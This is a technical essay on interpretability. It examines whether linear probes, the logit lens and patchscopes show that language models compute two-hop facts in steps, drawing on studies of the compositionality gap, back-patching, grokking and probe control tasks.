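# Whether linear probes reveal how language models compute functions

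## What a linear probe measures and what counts as a mechanism

A linear probe is a simple function that researchers train to predict some fact from a neural network's internal activity. Interpretability researchers study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and they hope to use probes to learn, for example, whether a language model works through a problem in steps.

A person who knows the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* probably first identifies the author, John Boyne, and then recalls that he was born in 1971. If x is the title, f maps a book to its author, and g maps an author to a birth year, then the answer is g(f(x)). A language model that outputs 1971 may also compute the author first, or it may map the title directly to the year, much as people recall that 7 × 8 is 56 without adding up eights.

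The example comes from *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), in which Khandelwal and Pavlick of Brown University gave language models eighteen such two-hop tasks. The intermediate value is f(x), here John Boyne. Some tasks have a second one, g(x). For example, adding 10 to 699 and then doubling gives 1418, but so does doubling 699 to get 1398 and then adding 20, so 1398 is also an intermediate value. The book task has no g(x) because books have no birth year. On the compositional route, the model computes the intermediate value and uses it to reach the answer. On the direct route, which Khandelwal and Pavlick also call idiomatic, the model gets from x to the answer without it.

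Each prompt gives ten titles with their years, followed by a new title with the year left blank. The prompts usually omit a task description, because naming the two steps might push the model towards taking them. The model outputs 1971 by either route, so finding out which one it took requires examining its internal computation.

### From the title to the year

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Heartbreak Hotel", a song title in the same study, becomes the three tokens "Heart", "break" and "Hotel". For every token in its vocabulary, the model stores an embedding, a vector of d numbers, where d ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The model first looks up the embedding of each token in Boyne's title. At this point, a token's embedding doesn't depend on the tokens around it, so "Boy" has the same embedding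 here as in any other sentence.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as a set of running sums. Each token position has a vector, the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

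$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, and researchers credit it with much of the recall of facts. So on the compositional route one can imagine attention gathering the pieces of the title at its last token, an MLP adding something that stands for John Boyne, and a later layer turning that into 1971. On the direct route the middle event does not happen, or it happens and plays no part in producing the year.

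That last possibility is real because each layer adds its output to the stream, where it stays until another layer cancels it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The stream could encode John Boyne because titles and authors occur together in text, even if no later part of the model uses that information to answer this question.

At the end comes the unembedding. Every token in the vocabulary has a second vector, its unembedding, and the model scores each token by the dot product of that vector with the final state of the stream at the last position. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as the definition of a language model:

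$$\Pr(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\right),$$

with λ(x) for the final state that the prompt x produces and γ(y) for the unembedding of token y. Despite the name, unembedding does not undo embedding. A model with no layers at all, whose unembedding simply reversed its embedding, would repeat the token it had just received, whereas its job is to predict the token that comes next. "John" as input and "John" as output are therefore two different vectors.

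### Reading a vector from the middle of the model

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether h, the residual stream at some middle layer at the last token of the title, encodes John Boyne.

She could train a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool as a way to study what each layer of a network contributes. The formula is

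$$\text{prediction} = Wh + b,$$

where W is a matrix and b a vector, both fitted to labelled examples: many titles, the activations they produce, and the right author for each. Every author gets one row of W. That row is a direction in the space of activations, and the author's score is how far h extends along it, plus a constant. If the probe names the right author for titles that it did not meet in training, then the author is linearly readable from h.

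Training lets a probe find a value in whatever direction it lies, including directions unrelated to the model's output. But because it is trained, a probe can only choose among the authors in its training data, and it needs other books by Boyne to learn his row. A probe that outputs "John Boyne" may also be relying on a correlate, such as the fact that the title belongs to a children's book about the Second World War. If the probe fails, the value may be absent from h or present in a form that no linear function can extract.

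The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the unfinished vector:

$$\text{scores} = W_U h_\ell.$$

Barez and colleagues describe the result as what the model would predict if computation stopped at that layer. If "John" ranks near the top halfway through the model and the year ranks above it in later layers, the model seems to work in two successive steps. The method doesn't require listing the authors in advance or fitting a function that could learn the task by itself.

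But the lens only picks up what lies along the unembedding directions, and the middle layers may keep information elsewhere. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, warn that the same feature may take a different form at different layers, in which case the unembedding would not correctly decode a vector from layer ten. The lens also reads one token at a time. Khandelwal and Pavlick handle longer names by looking for only the first token, and they drop examples in which two of the values they want to tell apart begin with the same one. In Boyne's case they therefore look for "John", which would also match John Steinbeck. Similarly, if a tokenizer splits 1971 into "197" and "1", the first token identifies only the decade.

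Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed having the model itself put the vector into words. A patchscope copies h from the run on the original prompt to a chosen position in a run on a different prompt, and the model continues from there. Khandelwal and Pavlick use a version called the token identity patchscope alongside the logit lens. Its second prompt is a list of random tokens, each written twice, followed by a placeholder whose vector h replaces. Because the prompt repeats each token, the model tends to output whichever token h most resembles when the remaining layers process it.

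Those remaining layers make a patchscope more flexible than either linear tool, but harder to interpret. Nothing else from the original prompt can enter the new one, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the later computation can add information that the vector did not hold. If h is inserted into a prompt that asks who wrote the book and the model answers "John Boyne", h may have contained only the title, and the model may have retrieved the author in the later layers. A list of repeated tokens gives the model less opportunity to do this. Barez and colleagues also worry that a transplanted vector puts the model into a state that did not occur in training, which may by itself make the reading less reliable.

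### What "linear representation" can mean

Researchers often justify linear tools with the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the idea that networks store concepts as directions in activation space. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is several related claims and that people switch between them without noticing. For two-hop tasks, three claims need to be kept separate.

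A linear probe tests the claim that some value is linearly readable from the activations. In the John Boyne example, the claim is that the intermediate value is readable at a particular layer and token position.

Another is that the whole task is a linear map. Let x now stand for the vector of the title (Khandelwal and Pavlick average the embeddings of its tokens) and y for the vector of the answer (they take the unembedding of its first token). The task is a linear map if a single matrix M gives y = Mx for every book. This definition uses only vectors from the two ends of the model, not from its middle layers.

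The remaining claim is that the task is a geometric translation, y = x + b, with the same vector b for every book. The idea goes back to word embeddings. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example, in which adding a "male to female" vector to the embedding of "king" produces a vector near the embedding of "queen".

Translations are far more rigid than matrices. With vectors of 3,000 numbers, a translation has 3,000 numbers to fit and a matrix has nine million. A translation also preserves differences, so that two titles that lie some distance apart must have answers exactly as far apart. Boyne has written more than one book, and all of them have the answer 1971. An exact translation would need all those titles to share one vector, which they do not, so a task like this can only ever be approximately a translation, and researchers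 measure how close it comes. A matrix has no such difficulty, because it can flatten the directions in which the titles differ. (Strictly, a bare matrix does not include translations as a special case. A matrix plus a fixed vector does.)

Yao and colleagues show that a translation vector and a row of a probe are different kinds of object, even though each is a list of d numbers. Suppose we rescale the activations so that the first number in every vector doubles. A translation vector whose first number is 3 now has a 6 there, while a probe whose first weight is 3 needs a weight of 1.5 to make the same predictions. They conclude that claims about the two can both be true without supporting each other.

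According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues proved in 2024 that three senses of linear representation agree under a suitable inner product, the rule for computing lengths and angles. The three senses are word pairs that share a direction, a concept that a probe can measure, and a concept that one can change by adding a vector. The proof covers only the last layer before the unembedding, but intermediate values are of interest mainly in earlier layers.

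The distinction matters because researchers use the claims as evidence for opposite conclusions. They take "the model represents the author linearly" to favour the compositional route, and "the model represents the task linearly" to favour the direct one. Neither inference holds by definition. If getting from book to author were a translation by $b_1$, and from author to year a translation by $b_2$, then the whole task would be a translation by $b_1 + b_2$, with the author as an intermediate step. Khandelwal and Pavlick propose, based on measurements, that translations are associated with direct processing.

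### Mechanisms, and where researchers disagree

Barez and colleagues use "mechanism" for the organisation of activations and transformations that together produce a behaviour. An account of a mechanism must therefore name the variables and steps that lead to the answer, and changing a variable must change the output as those steps predict. If the model finds the author's birth year, 1971, through a variable that holds the author, then replacing John Boyne with Jane Austen in that variable alone should change the output to 1775. Some other change would not be enough, since damaging almost any part of a network changes its output. If the output stayed the same, that would count against the proposed mechanism, though the model might hold a second copy of the author somewhere.

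The three reading tools don't change the run that produces the answer, so they cannot meet this standard on their own. Barez and colleagues exclude plain probing from mechanistic interpretability for this reason. Researchers who want to meet the standard use activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Some also require causal abstraction, a formal match between the network's responses and those of an algorithm. Both routes may also be active at once. The residual stream is a sum, so one part of the model could raise the score of 1971 by way of the author while another raises it from the title alone.

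There are four views about what the readings show. The first is that an intermediate value appearing in the middle layers, before the answer does, shows that the model computes in steps. Sceptics reply that the model may not use a value that can be read from it, and that a reading without an intervention is little evidence of mechanism. A third view is that the position of a task's inputs relative to its answers in the embedding spaces determines which route the model takes. The fourth is that much of the structure models compute with is not linear, so linear tools can miss it or misdescribe it. One paper can support more than one view, and Khandelwal and Pavlick's contains evidence for both the first and the third.

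Where the views do conflict, it is over three questions:

- If no tool finds John Boyne in the stream, did the model take the direct route, or did the tools miss him?
- Can interventions establish which values a model uses, given that the researcher decides where to intervene and what counts as the variable?
- Do translations really predict the route better than linear maps do, and if so, is that because of how models compute or because of how researchers fit the two?

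## The view that a readable intermediate value shows step-by-step computation

If the logit lens finds "John" in the middle layers and 1971 in later ones, the obvious interpretation is that the model worked out the author first. For this to be a good inference, linear tools should be able to detect values that later layers need, and those values should appear in the right order and more in some tasks than others. There is evidence for both conditions.

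### Why linear tools should find anything

Transformers contain many nonlinear steps, so it is a little surprising that multiplying their activations by a matrix recovers anything meaningful. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the architecture leaves no alternative. They make four assumptions, which they say hold for GPT-2, Llama and similar models. Two of these are the additive residual stream and the linear unembedding. The others are that the model applies the same weights at every token position, and that attention multiplies the stream by a matrix when it carries information from one position to another. (Attention also computes how much each position should take from the others, and that part is nonlinear.)

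Now take the feature "which author is this about?". Saurez and colleagues call a feature communicable if several contexts can share the same value of it, as different books by Boyne do, and if a linear interface can recover that value. In symbols, there has to be a vector w such that

$$w^\top h(c) = k(v(c)) \quad \text{for every context } c,$$

where h(c) is the stream in context c, v(c) is the author, and k assigns a number to each author. Their theorem is that the information about a communicable feature lies in a subspace that stays the same across contexts. The proof is short. Two contexts with the same author must give the same value of $w^\top h$, so the difference between their activations is at right angles to w. If w = (2, 1), for example, the activations (1, 3) and (2, 1) both give 5. They differ by (1, −2), a direction that w ignores. Whatever else varies between two titles by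 Boyne, their activations agree along w, so a probe that has learned w from some of his titles should work on the rest.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the definition of a communicable feature already includes linear decodability. The theorem implies that a linear probe can read the author if a later component reads the author through a linear map, but it doesn't establish whether later components do so. Saurez and colleagues accept that features that control where a model attends may be an exception. MLPs seem to be a bigger problem for two-hop tasks, since they do much of the recall of facts. An MLP first multiplies the stream by a matrix, then applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, so it can respond to combinations of activations that no single linear readout recovers.

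Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96, and replaced its unembedding with a small nonlinear network. The model got about 95% of the validation problems right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. From some random starting points, training arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded in exactly those runs. Saurez and colleagues conclude that representations become linear because linear readouts force them to. That seems plausible, but it also means that a network can compute with information a linear probe can't read, as long as whatever uses that information is nonlinear.

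Their tests on language models give more direct support. They compared the activations for a country's name with the activations for phrases that imply the country without naming it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Across four datasets, including the one on countries, between 86% and 98% of the attention heads in Llama 3 (8B) produced activations for the phrases that were closer to those for the right name than to those for the wrong ones. A classifier that used only the name vectors, with no training, picked the right country out of five 83% of the time. That figure is for the best of the model's thousand or so heads, so it overstates how well a typical head does. Getting from the Eiffel Tower to France is the kind of step a model takes in the first hop of a two-hop task, and here the result does appear as a direction that the model also uses for the word "France".

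### Eighteen tasks and a score

Khandelwal and Pavlick wanted tasks that people would naturally solve in two steps but that differ a lot in content. Their eighteen tasks have between 743 and 4,996 examples each:

| Subject | f | g | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | antonym | into Spanish, German or French | bogus → authentic → auténtico |
| Creative works | book to author, song to artist, film to director | birth year | Cape Fear → Martin Scorsese → 1942 |
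| Places | landmark or park to country | capital | Taq-i Kisra → Iraq → Baghdad |
| Universities | person to university | year or founder | Ezra Abbot → Bowdoin College → James Bowdoin |
| Products | product to company | chief executive or headquarters | NES-101 → Nintendo → Shuntaro Furukawa |
| Numbers | add 10, add 100, take the remainder modulo 20, or turn words into digits | double | 922 → 1022 → 2044 |
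| Spelling | drop the last letter | reverse | responsible → responsibl → lbisnopser |
| Colours | rotate the hue by 120° | name the colour | 8a735a → 598a73 → dimgray |

The ten examples in each prompt never share a value with the query. If the query is about one of Boyne's books, none of the examples is about another, so the model can't copy 1971 from them.

Most of the analysis concerns Llama 3 (3B), a model from Meta with three billion parameters. Khandelwal and Pavlick keep only the examples in which the model solves each hop when asked about it separately. For the book task, it must answer Boyne when given the title and 1971 when given Boyne. Where g(x) exists, the model must also solve the hops that go through g(x). The main analysis covers the examples where the model also gets the whole composition right, and drops any task with fewer than ten of them. This removes six tasks, including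 songs, both university tasks and colours, and leaves twelve.

For each remaining example they apply the logit lens at every layer, to every token from the start of the query's input to the end of the prompt. They convert the rank of each value's first token into a reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank. Suppose that at the last token of Boyne's title "John" ranks 200th in layer 8, 4th in layer 14 and 50th in layer 20, and that it ranks 2nd at the end of the prompt in layer 16. The reciprocal ranks are 0.005, 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. If no other reading puts "John" higher, the score of this example is 0.5, because Khandelwal and Pavlick take the highest reciprocal rank that any intermediate value reaches at any layer or position:

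$$\text{score} = \max_{z,\ \text{layer},\ \text{position}} \frac{1}{\text{rank of } z}.$$

Here z is f(x) or, where the task has one, g(x). A score of at least 0.5 means an intermediate value was at some point one of the two most likely tokens. A score below 0.1 means no intermediate value was ever among the ten most likely.

Luck doesn't explain high scores, even though each score is the best of about 200 readings, taken at the perhaps seven positions of a short title and the rest of the prompt in each of the model's 28 layers. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so if ranks were random, a given token would reach the top two somewhere in those readings only about 0.3% of the time. The association between titles and authors might explain high scores.

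### What the scores look like

Khandelwal and Pavlick also plot the reciprocal rank of each value layer by layer, and call the curves a processing signature. They were looking for an extension of the pattern Merullo and colleagues had seen in one-hop tasks, where x appears first in the residual stream and the answer then replaces it. Averaged over all examples Llama 3 (3B) gets right, the curves match what the step-by-step view predicts, with x peaking first, then f(x), then the answer.

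The average hides large differences between tasks. When the model finds an antonym and translates it into Spanish, the English antonym shows up clearly before the Spanish word does. When it gives the birth year of a film's director, the director doesn't show up at all, even though the model names the director correctly when asked. Results also differ between adding 10 and then doubling and adding 100 and then doubling, though only one number changes.

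These differences make the view more convincing than a uniform result would have. "Martin" does not appear in the logit lens when the model processes *Cape Fear*, even though the film is strongly associated with Martin Scorsese. It should appear if the lens only picked up associations, so the lens seems to be sensitive to something more specific than which words tend to occur together.

Individual examples also tend to score either low or high. In Llama 3 (3B), 82% score either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Nearly all antonym-then-Spanish examples are at the high end and nearly all film-to-birth-year examples are at the low end, while the scores for x + 100 are spread more evenly. In the other four models that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested, which have up to 13 billion parameters, the figure is between 77% and 85%. This split is what one would expect if a model either computes the intermediate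 value or skips it. However, the exact percentages depend on which tasks are in the set, and reciprocal rank exaggerates the split somewhat because ranks 3 to 10 all fall between 0.1 and 0.33.

The antonym tasks deserve some suspicion because they provide the clearest signatures. "Authentic" and "auténtico" mean the same thing, so their unembeddings may well point in similar directions. If they do, a model computing the Spanish word directly could raise the English word's score as a side effect. The English word peaks earlier, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a model trained mostly on English might give a higher score to the English word for any partly formed concept. The token identity patchscope gave broadly similar results, but its intermediate values rise before the answer or together with it, so the order is less clear than with the logit lens.

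Across tasks, the score is only weakly related to accuracy. The r² is 0.22, so differences in the score account for about a fifth of the variation in accuracy, and in the other models r² ranges from 0.08 to 0.45. A stronger relation might be expected if the model got these questions right by computing f(x). Khandelwal and Pavlick take this to mean that the model can answer correctly by either route. They also looked at examples where the model knew both hops but got the composition wrong. On average, f(x) is harder to read in these examples. When they separated the tasks, however, many of the failures also had a clear f(x), and they attribute the average difference to the mix of tasks in each group rather than to a failure to compute f(x).

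They write that a signal in the logit lens doesn't guarantee that the model uses the value. But they find it compelling that these particular values appear in the space from which the model produces its output, and they offer further evidence from an activation patching test, which had its largest effect in the antonym tasks. They are similarly careful about the direct route, which they define by the absence of a *detectable* signature.

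### The compositionality gap

Models often give both facts correctly when asked for them separately, but still fail to combine them. Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2022, after finding it in the GPT-3 family. Among questions for which a model gets every step right separately, the gap is the share it gets wrong when the steps are combined. If a model can name the author and the author's birth year for 100 books, but gives the right year from the title for only 40, the gap is 60%.

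Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of between 20% and 100% for Llama 3 (3B), depending on the task. How often the model solved the hops had no relation to how often it solved the composition (r² = 0.00). They then took four tasks, with 100 examples of each, and compared a wider range of models:

| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1B to 405B parameters | 72% falling to 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1B to 32B parameters | 74% falling to 49% |
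| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, which reasons before it answers | 18% |

The gains from size shrink as models get larger. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did as well as the instruction-tuned version with 405 billion. The reasoning models had up to 2,000 tokens to work with, so they could write down "John Boyne" and then read it back. Their smaller gaps are therefore not evidence that they combine facts better in a single forward pass.

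Some of the gap probably comes from models failing to work out the task, which the prompts don't name, rather than from trouble composing facts. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published newer measurements in 2026, using questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions right and 34% of three-hop questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, better than its successor, Opus 4.5. This is progress, because earlier models had mostly succeeded on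 such questions through memorised answers and shortcuts. However, subtracting these accuracies from 100% doesn't give the compositionality gap, because some of the errors may come from not knowing one of the facts.

If the model always computed f(x) and then applied g, as it does when asked about each hop separately, there would be no gap. In the failed examples, the model either uses a direct route that it hasn't learned well enough or starts the two steps and goes wrong between them. The second possibility would explain why f(x) is often readable in those examples.

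### Hops in the order of the layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, propose a specific way for the steps to fail. A transformer runs each layer once, in a fixed order. If the model stores facts about people in its early layers, and also needs those layers to work out who the person is, then the layers that store the facts have already run by the time it identifies the person.

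Biran and colleagues built 82,020 queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A typical one is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate value is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. These prompts spell out both steps, something Khandelwal and Pavlick mostly avoid. To filter out shortcuts, Biran and colleagues also gave each model two shortened versions of each query, one without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") and one without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"), and threw out any query the model could still answer. The second test removes cases where the model simply associates "Imagine" with Yoko Ono.

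They then examined six models from the Llama and Pythia families with a patchscope that prompts the model to name and describe the entity a vector encodes. When a model answered correctly, they could find the intermediate entity (the equivalent of John Lennon) at the last token of the song title in 46% to 75% of cases, and the answer (the equivalent of Yoko Ono) at the last token of the prompt in 71% to 86%. In the 40-layer Llama 2 (13B), the intermediate entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9. The order was the same in all six models.

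The order is less tidy at the last token of the prompt. Lennon often appears there too, as expected if the model passes him along for the second hop. But in three of the six models, he first appears there later, on average, than Ono does. This may not mean much, because the averages cover somewhat different sets of queries, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that the last token first receives Lennon and then turns him into Ono. The test is also lenient. Biran and colleagues tried inserting each vector at every layer, generated three continuations each time, and counted a success if any of them was about Lennon, so the later layers had many chances to supply what the vector lacked.

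Biran and colleagues also checked that information travels from the song title to the end of the prompt. In one test, they blocked the last token from attending to the title over seven consecutive layers to see whether the answer changed. Combined with two methods of looking for Lennon at the last token, this gave a positive result in 78% to 97% of the correct cases. The blocking test alone doesn't show whether the model goes through Lennon, because a model that went directly from "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono" would also need information from the title.

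Their most interesting experiment is back-patching. They take queries that a model gets wrong even though it can recall both facts, record the vector at some token in a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same token, and run the remaining layers. If the model identifies Lennon at layer 15 but looks up spouses at layer 10, back-patching lets layer 10 use the result from layer 15. It produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and the token.

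One would expect this result from the step-by-step view, and it would be hard to predict from a purely direct one. The test is somewhat lenient, though, because a query counts as fixed if any pair of layers works, and a model with 32 layers has nearly 500 pairs. Biran and colleagues say back-patching isn't a practical way to improve a model, since nobody knows in advance which pair to choose. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) instead attributes the result to stronger recall, in the early layers, of entities from the later hops, which doesn't require the hops to happen in order. Biran and colleagues call their decoding methods approximations and expect that models also use pathways other than the one they describe.

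Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, found a similar order in tasks that depend less on facts. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on fifteen two-step tasks. In one task, the model must find a word's antonym and capitalise it, so "fast" becomes "slow" and then "Slow". With the logit lens, "slow" peaks in the middle layers, and "Slow" overtakes it a few layers later. They report this pattern across their tasks, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick see it only in some of theirs.

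Yang and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on decoding. They gave the model five examples of the task in the prompt, then blocked attention to those examples from a chosen layer onwards. When the block starts very early, the model can't do the task, and when it starts late enough, the model answers "Slow" as usual. When it starts in a range of layers in between, the model outputs "slow", which is the right antonym without the capital letter. This shows that the model takes up the two parts of the task from the examples at different depths, which is slightly different from showing that it carries them out one after the other.

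In a further test, they averaged the activations at the last token over many prompts for a two-step task, then inserted the average into a prompt for just one of the steps, with no examples. They rated the strength of the effect on a scale where 0 is no improvement and 1 is as good as giving the model five examples. If a model gets 10% right without examples and 90% with them, and the inserted vector raises it to 74%, the strength is 0.8. The average for six representative tasks in Llama 3.1 (8B) was 0.66, but the two steps of a task can differ greatly. In the task that combined antonyms and capital letters, the strength was 0.92 for antonyms and 0.24 for capital letters. When the task was to name a landmark's country in French, it was 0.93 for finding the country and 0.02 for translating it, which is good evidence of a reusable vector for the first step but almost none for the second.

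The choice of tasks may explain why Yang and colleagues find the pattern more consistently than Khandelwal and Pavlick do. In Yang and colleagues' tasks, the second step is often a change of format or language, such as turning "Paris" into "paris". A model probably would not learn "France → paris" as a single fact, because people seldom write it, whereas a film and its director's birth year at least sometimes appear together. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks whose two parts are easy to distinguish, and that the parts may be harder to separate when they are similar. They also leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

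### Models that learn invented facts

One can rarely be sure that an ordinary language model's training data didn't contain the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoids this problem by training existing models, including Llama 3 (8B) and GPT-4o, on made-up facts. A model that combines a made-up fact with one it learned earlier can't have memorised the result, which didn't exist before. The models could do this in some cases, but they failed when both facts were made up. So ordinary language models do use the compositional route at least some of the time, and this conclusion doesn't depend on probes.

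Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on facts about an invented world of 2,000 entities, linked at random by 200 relations. The training data included the individual facts and some of the two-hop facts that follow from them. Wang and colleagues then tested the models on two-hop facts left out of the training data.

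After about 14,000 training steps, a model had learned more than 99% of its training data but had never got more than 9.2% of the new two-hop facts right. After roughly fifty times as much training, it got nearly all of them right, a kind of delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking. Wang and colleagues found a clear two-step mechanism inside the model. The first five layers retrieve the intermediate entity and store it at the position of the first relation. The last three layers combine it with the second relation and retrieve the answer.

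Wang and colleagues also offer an explanation of why training would lead to such a mechanism. If the training data contains nine two-hop facts for every individual fact, a model that memorises everything has to store ten facts for each individual one. A model that works in two steps needs to store at most two, one copy in the lower layers for the first hop and one in the upper layers for the second. In the long run, training tends to favour the solution that stores fewer facts, and it does so faster when there are more two-hop facts to memorise. When they raised the ratio to eighteen, the model reached 96.7% on the new facts before it had finished learning the training data.

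The need for two copies also explains a failure. Wang and colleagues trained a model on some individual facts without ever showing it a two-hop fact built from them. Even after two million training steps, it could not combine these facts with each other. Nothing in training pushed it to store a second copy of them in the upper layers, so it could complete the first hop but not look up the second. When Wang and colleagues built a version in which the upper layers reuse the weights of the lower ones, the model did learn to combine such facts, though slowly. Biran and colleagues explain the failures of ordinary models in much the same way, and their explanation would also account for the models that couldn't combine two made-up facts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the lack of a second copy may be why earlier studies of language models found good evidence for the first hop and less for the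 second.

Wang and colleagues' grokking experiments are probably the best evidence that transformers can compute in steps and that the logit lens can show the intermediate value when they do. The experiments used small models in an artificial world, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also include two cases in which the lens shows the intermediate value although the model doesn't use it to reach the answer. The first occurs when the model has only just memorised its training data, and the intermediate entity is already easy to read at layer 5. To test whether the model was using it, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation there with one from a run on a different input and counted how often the answer changed. The effect was very weak at the start of grokking and became strong only as the model learned to generalise. They conclude that the early model was mostly going straight from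 the question to a memorised answer. The second case involves facts that the model never learns to combine. The intermediate entity appears at layer 5 for these facts too, just as it does when the model succeeds.

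## The view that a readable value need not be a used value

Suppose a model encodes numbers linearly, so that there is a vector w with $w^\top h = x$ whenever the prompt contains the number x. A researcher trains a linear probe on the first layer to predict x + 10, the intermediate value in the task of adding 10 and then doubling. Training only has to find the weights w and a bias of 10:

$$w^\top h + 10 = x + 10.$$

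This probe is right for every number, including numbers missing from its training data. But the 10 comes from the probe's bias, and the model hasn't added anything. A probe with weights 2w and a bias of 20 could also read off the final answer, 2x + 20, before the model has done any arithmetic. Another could read off x + 37, which has nothing to do with the task.

In a similar task, the model takes the remainder of x modulo 20 before doubling. The remainder drops from 19 at 699 to 0 at 700, and a linear function of x can't reproduce such drops. For the numbers from 0 to 999, the best straight line explains about 0.04% of the variation in the remainder. So if a linear probe can read x mod 20 from the activations, they must contain more than a linear encoding of x. Even then, the model may not have computed the remainder for this task. It may always represent numbers by their digits or as points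 on circles, and either could make the remainder easy to read.

In the x + 10 example, the probe does a computation that the model didn't do. Sceptics also worry that a model might compute a value without using it to get the answer.

### Information and ease of access

If a probe finds the author at layer 14 but not at layer 2, it is tempting to say that layer 14 contains more information about the author. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that this can't be true in the usual mathematical sense of information. The mutual information between a value T and activations R is

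$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. With eight equally likely authors, H(T) is 3 bits, and activations that settle who the author is carry all 3.

A layer's activations are a function of the prompt, so the data-processing inequality implies that they can't carry more information about T than the prompt does. A book's title determines its author, so the prompt carries all 3 bits before the first layer runs. The model still has to retrieve the author from its weights, but this doesn't increase the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues also show that the activations of BERT, an early transformer, carry exactly as much information as the sentence, as long as no two sentences produce the same activations.

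Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a probe that learns a task is no different from one that finds the information in the activations. Researchers who want to measure information should therefore use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. But a perfect probe would do equally well on the activations of any model that preserves its input, so it would only reveal facts about language (or, in our example, about books). They suggest studying how easy information is to extract, though they don't define ease of extraction.

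Their experiments show that even deep probes partly measure how hard it is to find the information. They trained these probes to identify parts of speech in eleven languages, using either multilingual BERT or fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The probes did better with BERT in only five languages, by less than 9%, and did worse with it in several others. Perfect probes would never do worse with BERT, since a word's BERT vector determines which word it is, and therefore its fastText vector.

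*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers one way to measure how easily a value can be read from activations. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A more complicated probe therefore scores better only if it saves more bits on the labels than its description adds.

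Ease of access is the right thing to measure if later layers can only use what is easy for them to read. However, it doesn't solve the problem with x + 10, which is as easy to read as x. A later layer could go from x to 2x + 20 in one step, using its own matrix and bias, so the ease of reading x + 10 is no evidence that the model first adds 10 and then doubles the result.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the best-known test of whether a probe has learned the task by itself. They studied the language model ELMo with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They also created a control task, in which each distinct word gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can only do well on the control task by memorising which tag goes with which word. They defined selectivity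 as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

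The linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right, so even linear probes can memorise a lot. Adding a hidden layer barely improves accuracy on real tags but makes memorising much easier. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on accuracy alone, because the probe gets 96.3% from layers that have learned nothing. ELMo's first layer also scores higher than its second on accuracy but lower on selectivity. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials.

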